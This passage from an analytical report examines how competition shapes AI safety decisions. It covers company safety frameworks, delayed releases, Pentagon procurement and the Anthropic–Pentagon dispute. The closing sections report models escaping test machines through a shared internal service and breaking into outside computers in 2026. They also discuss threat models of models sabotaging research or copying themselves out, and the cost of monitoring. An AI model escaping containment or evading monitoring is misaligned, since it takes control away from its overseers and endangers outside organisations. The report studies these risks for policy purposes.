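Safety frameworks are supposed to protect testing and safeguards from this pressure by committing a company in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies. Nine companies set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development.

OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "high" if it could significantly increase existing dangers, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Such a model must have adequate safeguards before release. A model rated "critical" could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

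OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. In it, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. The clause did not affect o3, which OpenAI rated below "high" in every category.

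The reasoning behind the clause is that withholding a dangerous ability does little good once people can get it elsewhere. Suppose that a rival's unguarded model would enable 100 people to build a weapon, and that a second such model would enable only five more. If five developers in turn each release a model because five more people seems a small addition, together they add 25, and each compares its five with a larger total than the last one did. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far safeguards can weaken, but it also lets the least careful developer in the market determine how far the others may relax theirs.

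The condition of public notice is valuable because it would leave a dated record that a rival's release had caused a company to lower its safeguards, and company documents rarely provide such direct evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) welcomed the new framework's clearer structure and its attention to models used inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment." If so, OpenAI could lower its standards without invoking the clause about rivals.

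### Anthropic's policy change of February 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic's original 2023 policy tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with two lists. The first covered measures it would take regardless of its rivals, and the second, which was more demanding, covered what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the second list on its own.

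Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available.
- Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness and growth than about safety.
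- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need government help.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was therefore weakening a commitment because of competitive pressure that it expected but did not yet face.

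An appendix lists what the company still promises in relation to competitors. The main commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
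| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, where people worry most about corner-cutting. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts much the same behaviour, since the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. The second row is more encouraging and resembles the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm holds back as long as it can see the other doing so.

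Anthropic later narrowed the gap by writing in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. That leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time, when the pressure to release would be greatest.

Defenders of the change point out that the old promise was less firm than it looked. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider noted that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic could also have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels of safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected this easier option because it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

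Max Tegmark, who founded the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies rather than slow governments for the race, saying the companies stalled broad regulation for years, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. He said that all of them "succumb to the incentives." The charge of stalling regulation fits Anthropic less well than some others, since it has called for laws requiring risk assessments.

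A stronger objection comes from Anthropic's own account, in which the company says the old policy sped up work on safeguards because staff knew they could not launch without them. In May 2025, the company put the required protections against chemical and biological weapons in place. The new policy relies more on public goals that Anthropic will grade itself against and that are explicitly not "hard commitments". The embarrassment of missing a goal is likely to motivate a company less than being unable to launch.

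The change is among the best evidence that competition affects safety decisions, because Anthropic put the reason in writing. But it concerns a promise about future models, so it does not show that the company released any particular model too soon.

### Models that developers held back

Developers have also delayed or limited releases, sometimes while a rival was close behind. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In the meantime, outside partners studied how convincing readers found the model's text and how well software could detect it. Other researchers had also built a similar model by then, so withholding GPT-2 for longer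 would have achieved little.

Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Amodei told *Time* magazine that the company held it back to do more safety testing and to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT set off a race anyway, and Anthropic did not start selling Claude until March 2023. If Amodei's account is right, this restraint lost Anthropic the users and fame that ChatGPT gained by coming first.

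In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. They were meant to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a similar model. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better the model was at finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

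The restriction lasted about two months, which gave defenders time to repair some flaws. It had a clearer purpose than the delay of GPT-2 because every repair remained useful after the general release.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report and said that developers who followed the report's safeguards would not have to pause their most capable models. OpenAI thus slowed down while its main competitor was publicly declining to, which is the opposite of what a simple race model predicts.

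In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. It announced a broad release but initially limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

OpenAI's slowdown had limits. Its framework already required safeguards for a critical model during development, so the company was partly keeping a promise. It was also rewriting that framework, most of which dated from 2023, just as Astra reached the framework's highest threshold. The revision may have been overdue, since the original writers had to guess at dangers that were still theoretical, but it also gave OpenAI a chance to change that threshold. On 28 August, before the broad release, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model.

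### What caution earned

Delaying a release can also benefit a company. When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, it gained worldwide publicity as the maker of a model supposedly too dangerous to publish, and some researchers accused it of seeking attention. The delay cost OpenAI little revenue because it had no product based on GPT-2 to sell.

By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic could advertise both a major advance and a responsible attitude. A large model is also expensive to run, and a developer short of computing capacity gives up less by serving only a few organisations than one with capacity to spare. These points make the restriction weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a large loss for safety, but they don't show that the danger was invented. Epoch AI's review suggests that at least part of it was real.

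After customers complained about refusals, cost and the storage of their data, Anthropic released new versions of its safeguards in September. Interventions on medical and biological questions dropped, and Axios reported that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Customers clearly wanted less restrictive safeguards, whether or not the new ones were looser.

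Slowing Astra may have helped OpenAI keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Heidecke and several others with senior roles in safety or ethics had recently left. Both companies also faced a voluntary government review of new models, and a developer that holds back a hacking tool is likely to find officials easier to work with.

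Amodei openly treats the rewards for restraint as part of Anthropic's strategy. When recruits choose the company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why, and he writes that those employers then become much more interested in the practice. Customers can also reward restraint. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused some of the Pentagon's demands.

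If caution attracts staff, customers and official goodwill, commercial pressure does not always favour an early release. But these rewards depend on outsiders seeing the caution, so a company has more to gain from a restricted launch that makes headlines than from an extra two weeks of testing that nobody outside the company notices.

### Anthropic's share sale

The largest sums were at stake in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. In September, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the sale might value the company at nearly $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own sale at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the biggest such sale ever and reported that the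 company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day.

Each dollar of the offer price was worth $980 million to Anthropic. Bad news that cut the price by $5 would have cost it $4.9 billion, and after the sale a fall of 1% would have cost shareholders $17.5 billion. Either a delayed model or a serious accident could have caused such a fall, so the sale gave the company reasons both to show growth and to avoid a scandal.

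Anthropic did disclose unwelcome news before the sale. It had told investors that it might soon reach the point at which AI help doubles the pace of AI progress, its threshold for "highly capable" models. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it amended its prospectus on 10 November to say that it had reached that point, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research. The disclosure is only modest evidence of candour, since a company that hides important facts from investors risks being sued, and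 some investors may have read rapid progress as good news.

On 30 November, 11 days after the sale, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The timing invites suspicion because Anthropic launched a new model shortly before the sale and stopped launching them once it had the money.

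The timing may also have an innocent explanation. The company had just concluded that its research was speeding up sharply, which is a reason to stop and check regardless of the share price. Internal messages about the timing might settle the question, but none are public. The pause also cost less than it might seem, because the company could keep earning money from models already on the market. Investors do not seem to have lost confidence. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, although many other factors could have affected them.

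Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The decision not to release Claude in 2022 supports his claim. The pause will support it more strongly if Anthropic maintains the pause after a rival releases something better.

### What employees say about motives

In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter asking for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Axios reported in August that all the leading companies had adopted the word "pacing" and signed a "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

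The signatories asked for shared tools, which suggests they thought no company would slow down enough by itself, as the race models predict. But signing a letter carries little risk, especially once employers support the idea. The request was also about the speed of research, and the signatories did not accuse any company of launching a product before it was ready.

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026 after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, but he blamed competition only in Anthropic's case. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed how much was at stake. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no competitor would be as careful.

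Two senior researchers who remained at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. These statements carry some weight because they were awkward for an employer about to sell shares. They may also make the company look a little better than it is, since racing only to keep out worse people sounds better than racing for money.

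Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were explaining why companies build powerful AI at all. The people who tested GPT-4o and o3 are better witnesses to why a company released a model when it did, because they saw the deadlines themselves. Most of them spoke anonymously, which protects them from retaliation but makes it hard to check what they saw or whether they had a grievance. They may also have known that a date was fixed without knowing who fixed it or why. The accounts of GPT-4o are the most convincing because an OpenAI representative confirmed the short schedule and the date of Google's conference is public.

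## What defence ministries have ordered and bought

A defence ministry may give its reasons for hurrying in a signed order, whereas outsiders usually have to infer a company's reasons. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent commanders and senior officials a six-page AI strategy memorandum describing military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth told the department's AI office to get the newest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. Those 30 days have to cover installing the model on military networks, approving its security and testing it on military work. Developers' own tests only partly cover military work, because most of their customers are civilians. A model built for the public can be a poor fit even in a civilian agency. In 2025 the commercial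 version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic makes a separate version for national security users, but building and checking such a version takes time.

The memorandum also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive Congress's rule that major weapons programmes finish initial operational testing before full production. But chatbots and planning tools are rarely major weapons programmes, and many of the checks on them come from the department's own regulations.

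Hegseth included "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". He may have meant that officials should remove whatever slows testing down, or that testing is itself a blocker. The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second reading. A speech he gave that month is ambiguous in the same way. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that barriers to testing, among other things, now count as "operational risks".

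The memorandum's best-known judgement is that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, but officials also use it to mean agreement between offices. Under either meaning, he was telling officials to go ahead before alignment was settled.

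The reporting rules also encourage fast deployment. Leaders of seven priority projects must report their progress monthly, including how fast they deploy. A leader who holds back a system to investigate a fault will look slow at the next review. The department also plans to measure how much people use each system and how much it helps, and to base funding mainly on the results, so a useless tool should eventually lose its funding.

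The Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy departs less from earlier policy than its language suggests. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) calls it the third such strategy in four years and notes that the Biden administration's version also urged rapid adoption of commercial models. The new one leaves out the ethical use of AI but does not explicitly drop the department's preference for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons.

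### The case for fielding first

While testers work on a new system, soldiers have to fight with the old one, and some may die because of it. Suppose a tool for spotting incoming drones would save five lives a month, and a three-month test has a 20% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 40 people. Waiting for the test would lead to 15 deaths and prevent eight on average, so the army should field the tool now. If the chance is 50%, waiting would prevent 20 deaths on average, so the army should test first.

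Test results also go out of date. If a developer replaces its model every three months and a full military test takes six, the tested model will be two versions old by the time the test ends. A military that always insisted on complete testing would then never use a current model. The memorandum instead calls for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from users within days and updates that arrive before an enemy can adapt.

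Rivals also do not wait for a country to finish its tests. An army that revises its software monthly rather than yearly gets 12 chances a year to learn from its users instead of one. A government that thinks it may soon have to fight has good reason to want that experience beforehand. Many of the planned uses are also fairly harmless. One of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff, and a model that drafts a routine letter badly does little harm.

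This is a strong argument for fielding some systems early, but the balance depends on how likely and how serious a fault would be, which is what testing measures. Hegseth's memorandum applies the same rule to every project. A rule that suits letter-writing could be disastrous for another of the seven projects, which is to develop AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it.

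### Fewer people to check the results

Before issuing the strategy, Hegseth had already shrunk the office that would normally look for such faults in weapons. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of weapons and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals that included the test failures of the DIVAD air defence gun. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its workforce and drop any work the law did not require. Members of the congressional armed services committees quoted the size of the cuts from an audit in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

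| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapons programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The last row is calculated from the other two and is only a rough guide to workload, because the office also has military staff and some of its civilians do administrative work.

GAO's audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the cuts had simplified some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors they had taken on extra programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Hegseth's order also ended a support contract, and for about two months staff had trouble getting test data.

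Some staff worried that the armed services might avoid tests by using the "middle tier", a quicker route for buying prototypes and fielding weapons. The law does not explicitly require the office to oversee these projects. In February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of about 110 such projects, according to the senators' letter.

GAO relied partly on interviews with people whose colleagues had lost their jobs and who had reason to emphasise the damage. Its summary describes an increased risk but does not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. Such a case may be hard to find now because, according to the letter, the department had taken the office's unclassified annual reports off its website by 31 July 2026. The public could learn from those reports which weapons had failed their tests, so hearing of fewer failures after 2025 would not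 necessarily mean the weapons had improved.

A ministry can also save time by testing earlier instead of testing less, because testers who join early can find faults while the design is still easy to change. The August 2026 letter from members of Congress cites a GAO report of December 2025, which found that the policies for most weapons spending largely left out practices such as involving testers from the start. In the letter, the members said the Pentagon had not acted on any of the report's 13 recommendations.

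### Ukraine's cycle of use and revision

Ukraine's experience is the best evidence for fielding a system early and revising it in use. Russian forces jam the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot, often just before impact. Ukrainian developers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and keeps steering if the link fails. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit uses fewer than two drones for each hit instead of about seven.

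Units in the field tell the makers what went wrong, and the makers change the software or the radio, often within weeks, so the units can try again. Video from the drones usually shows whether they hit. Units can earn points for filmed strikes and spend them on equipment, so makers of drones that don't work lose orders.

Longer testing before use could not have replaced this cycle, because the enemy keeps changing the conditions. The American satellite-guided Excalibur shell had been in service for years before Ukraine received it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the shell was about 70% effective when Ukraine first used it and 6% effective six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same year that many small American drones also performed poorly in Ukraine, and Adam Bry, the chief executive of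 the drone maker Skydio, acknowledged their bad reputation there.

The hit rates come from wartime reports rather than controlled trials, and Ukraine's situation was unusually favourable to early use. The drones were cheap, a person chose the target, and a miss usually left the unit no worse off than if it had waited. The army was also short of shells, so the alternative was often not to fire. Software that picks targets from intelligence files lacks these advantages, and its errors are hard to detect because video of a strike on the wrong person still shows a successful hit.

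### Drone boats and a battlefield network

In August 2023 the Pentagon set a target of fielding thousands of drones within two years to counter China's larger forces. Several programmes had problems as the deadline approached. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an unmanned boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and another had hit it and run over its deck. In an earlier incident, a drone boat under tow accelerated suddenly and capsized the boat towing it. The towing boat's captain was thrown into the water but not seriously hurt. Reuters traced the incidents to software failures and human error, and reported that the Pentagon had paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

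That November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen drone boats running software from the defence company Anduril had failed during a Navy exercise in May, and that Navy personnel had warned that lives were at risk. It also reported that Ukrainian forces had stopped using one model of Anduril attack drone in 2024 because it crashed and missed its targets. Anduril replied that it tests constantly, expects to fail often and corrects the problems it finds.

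Anduril led a team, including the data company Palantir, that was building a prototype of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, a network that gives commanders and soldiers shared data and software. In September 2025 an Army technology official wrote in an internal memorandum that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk", because the Army could not control who saw what, monitor what users did or verify that the software was secure. Breaking Defense and Reuters reported on the memorandum in October. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, and the Army said it had dealt with the problems.

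The makers have a good point, because tests are meant to find faults. No soldier is known to have died because of these faults, and the Army says it fixed its network within weeks of the warning. The link to the deadline is also uncertain, since none of these reports shows that anyone skipped a test to meet it. The cases do show how important it is to check for faults. The boats' faults were obvious, but a network that lets an unauthorised person read a file appears to work normally until an auditor checks it.

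### What secrecy hides in China and Israel

American officials cite China as a reason for haste, but there is little public evidence of what China has fielded. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The notices show that it is buying from private companies and universities as well as state arms makers, but not whether the products work or how the military tests them. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of the same centre reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts, many of whom complained of poor data, unreliable networks and inadequate testing. These experts may have exaggerated the problems to win funding, just as American officials may exaggerate China's progress. If China's commanders distrust their own systems,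 the Pentagon may be hurrying because it overestimates how fast China is moving.

The evidence that Israel has used AI in war comes largely from leaks. In April 2024 the news site *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The sources said that the army had approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample and finding it right about 90% of the time, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. If a 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer described constant pressure to produce more targets.

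The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, this case is more serious than any of the American ones, because commanders knew the error rate and used the system to decide whom to kill. Whether Lavender was unfinished depends on what accuracy the army required of it, and the army has not published the requirement or the results of the check.

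### Anthropic's two exceptions

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said Claude was not ready for a particular military use. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". According to the court order, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January memorandum then made "any lawful use" a standard term for all the Pentagon's AI contracts.

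Anthropic gave different reasons for the two exceptions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not caught up with AI. He objected to weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved mainly because today's best models "are simply not reliable enough", but wrote that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted.

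The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as WFMD, a Maryland radio station, reported. The immediate question was therefore who decides when a model is ready. Elected leaders answer for military decisions, and an army cannot easily fight with tools whose makers may object halfway through an operation. Officials feared such an objection after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. A maker, though, knows more than its customer about how its model fails, and a customer that refuses to listen when the maker says a model is not ready loses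 the benefit of that knowledge.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats implied Claude was both dangerous and essential. He refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

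OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force. In a leaked note to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). He apologised for the note's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Whatever its exact terms, OpenAI's quick agreement meant that Anthropic's refusal hurt the Pentagon less. In the formal models, a second racer similarly makes it pointless for the first to slow down alone.

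Meanwhile, the military went on using Claude. Goldman cites a *Washington Post* report that a targeting system called Maven, which included Claude, helped identify and rank targets during American operations in Iran. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and Anthropic offered to keep supplying them at nominal cost in the meantime. The removal was still under way on 11 September, when Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials had fast-tracked it. Switching models is also risky, because analysts have to check that the new model does each task at least as well as the old one.

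In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Having several suppliers protects troops if one model fails or one company withdraws. It also weakens the bargaining position of any supplier that asks for more time, since the Pentagon can turn to the others.

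### What the judges decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that Anthropic could not access a deployed model to disable it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials had kept negotiating after the designation, telling the company "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government.

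The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the other designation and in April declined to suspend it, citing the needs of "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but thought this made no difference. It reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever.

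That reasoning applies to every supplier, and the Pentagon's 30-day rule makes the problem worse because frequent updates leave the military relying more often on training choices that its own testers have had little time to examine. The White House directive is meant to address this by requiring that nobody can modify or disable a system troops rely on without prior approval, and it also calls for fielded systems to be robust and controllable. Officials who take these requirements seriously will need time to examine each update, but the January memorandum gives them a reason not to take that time.

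Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered sabotage and deceit, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Vincent reported that seventeen former officials gave a similar warning in October, saying the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

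The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin attributed the action to Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals majority attributed it to the company's refusal of a contract term. If the majority is right, the government penalised a company for declining to sell a system for a use it considered unsafe. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. This is good evidence of pressure on suppliers, but it doesn't show harm from an unfinished weapon, because nobody has shown that the military used Claude, or any model that replaced it, to attack without human involvement.

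### When the government slows a release

In June 2026 the same administration moved to restrict access to new models. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI then released it in stages. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that Mythos 5 came back first, for limited use, after the Commerce Secretary wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Both Anthropic models were available again by 1 July.

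These limits are compatible with the Pentagon's hurry, since a government may want a powerful model for its own forces while keeping it from everyone else. But they restrict who can use a model regardless of whether it works, so they could block a reliable hacking tool and would allow a faulty office assistant.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that the United States would win the AI race by favouring innovation and departed from that strategy "at our peril". Axios also reported that Chinese systems had already matched the best American models on cybersecurity in two evaluations. If so, holding back an American model does little to stop an attacker who can use a Chinese one. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported regulation but said it was hard to build with "a moving target". Siméon Campos, an entrepreneur, warned that if benchmarks were fixed,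 developers might train their models to pass them.

A government can slow several competitors at once, which a single company cannot do. By restricting both Anthropic and OpenAI, officials reduced the advantage either could gain from the other's delay, but they could not restrict Chinese developers in the same way. It is not known whether the pause prevented any harm. Officials did not publish a test that the models had failed or a standard the models had to meet before returning, so developers could not tell how much extra testing officials would require for the next launch.

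Earlier government access could also give the Pentagon more time to test models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June executive order that calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. If military testers shared that access, they could have up to 60 days with a model before the Pentagon's deadline, twice as long as the January memorandum allows. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether any military testers have used it.

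## Containment and models kept inside the company

Evaluation windows, system cards and the government's early access to new models all depend on a planned release. They do little about harm a model causes earlier, while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally. In 2026, AI models broke into outside organisations' computers during tests, some of which a developer was running to prepare for a release.

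### Why a check at release comes too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argued that a powerful AI model, unlike a car or a toy, can endanger people who never use it, even before its release. Testing a toy for choking hazards just before it goes on sale makes sense because the toy endangers nobody until a child has it. An AI model could be stolen by criminals or secretly misused by employees before then. It could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company.

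Training a model is also harder to undo than using it, because a company can end internal misuse by switching the model off, but the model's files remain worth stealing. METR therefore recommended that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it, secure the model they have before building a stronger one, and test a model for dangerous abilities before many employees use it. METR still considered tests before release necessary.

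METR also wanted developers to disclose dangerous abilities in models they had not released. It did not ask companies to publish everything, because it acknowledged that secrecy gives some protection against thieves. The incidents of 2026 confirmed its warning about models acting against their developers' wishes, but they are not evidence about theft or employee misuse.

### The temptation to loosen the limits

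Long before ChatGPT, writers on AI safety identified a related problem with keeping a superhuman AI in a "box". An AI that cannot affect anything outside its box is safe but useless. Its owner gains something by reading its answers, more by letting it run programs, and still more by connecting it to the internet and leaving it to work overnight. Each step brings an immediate benefit, while the added risk is uncertain and may fall on other people. As the AI becomes more capable, each step becomes more dangerous but also more tempting, because the owner gains more from it.

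OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet access, but the company had connected them to a shared internal service that the models needed for their work. In July 2026, the models got out through that connection.

Monitoring a model also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. A developer that stopped monitoring could therefore do up to 20% more of this work on the same chips. If that made it 20% faster overall, rivals in Han and colleagues' model of a close race would also stop monitoring unless the risk of a ruinous setback was above 72%. The gain in speed would probably be smaller, because research also depends on people and ideas.

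The argument is weaker when the developer suffers the damage. If a model breaks its developer's servers or leaks its developer's secrets, the developer has a selfish reason to tighten the limits.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

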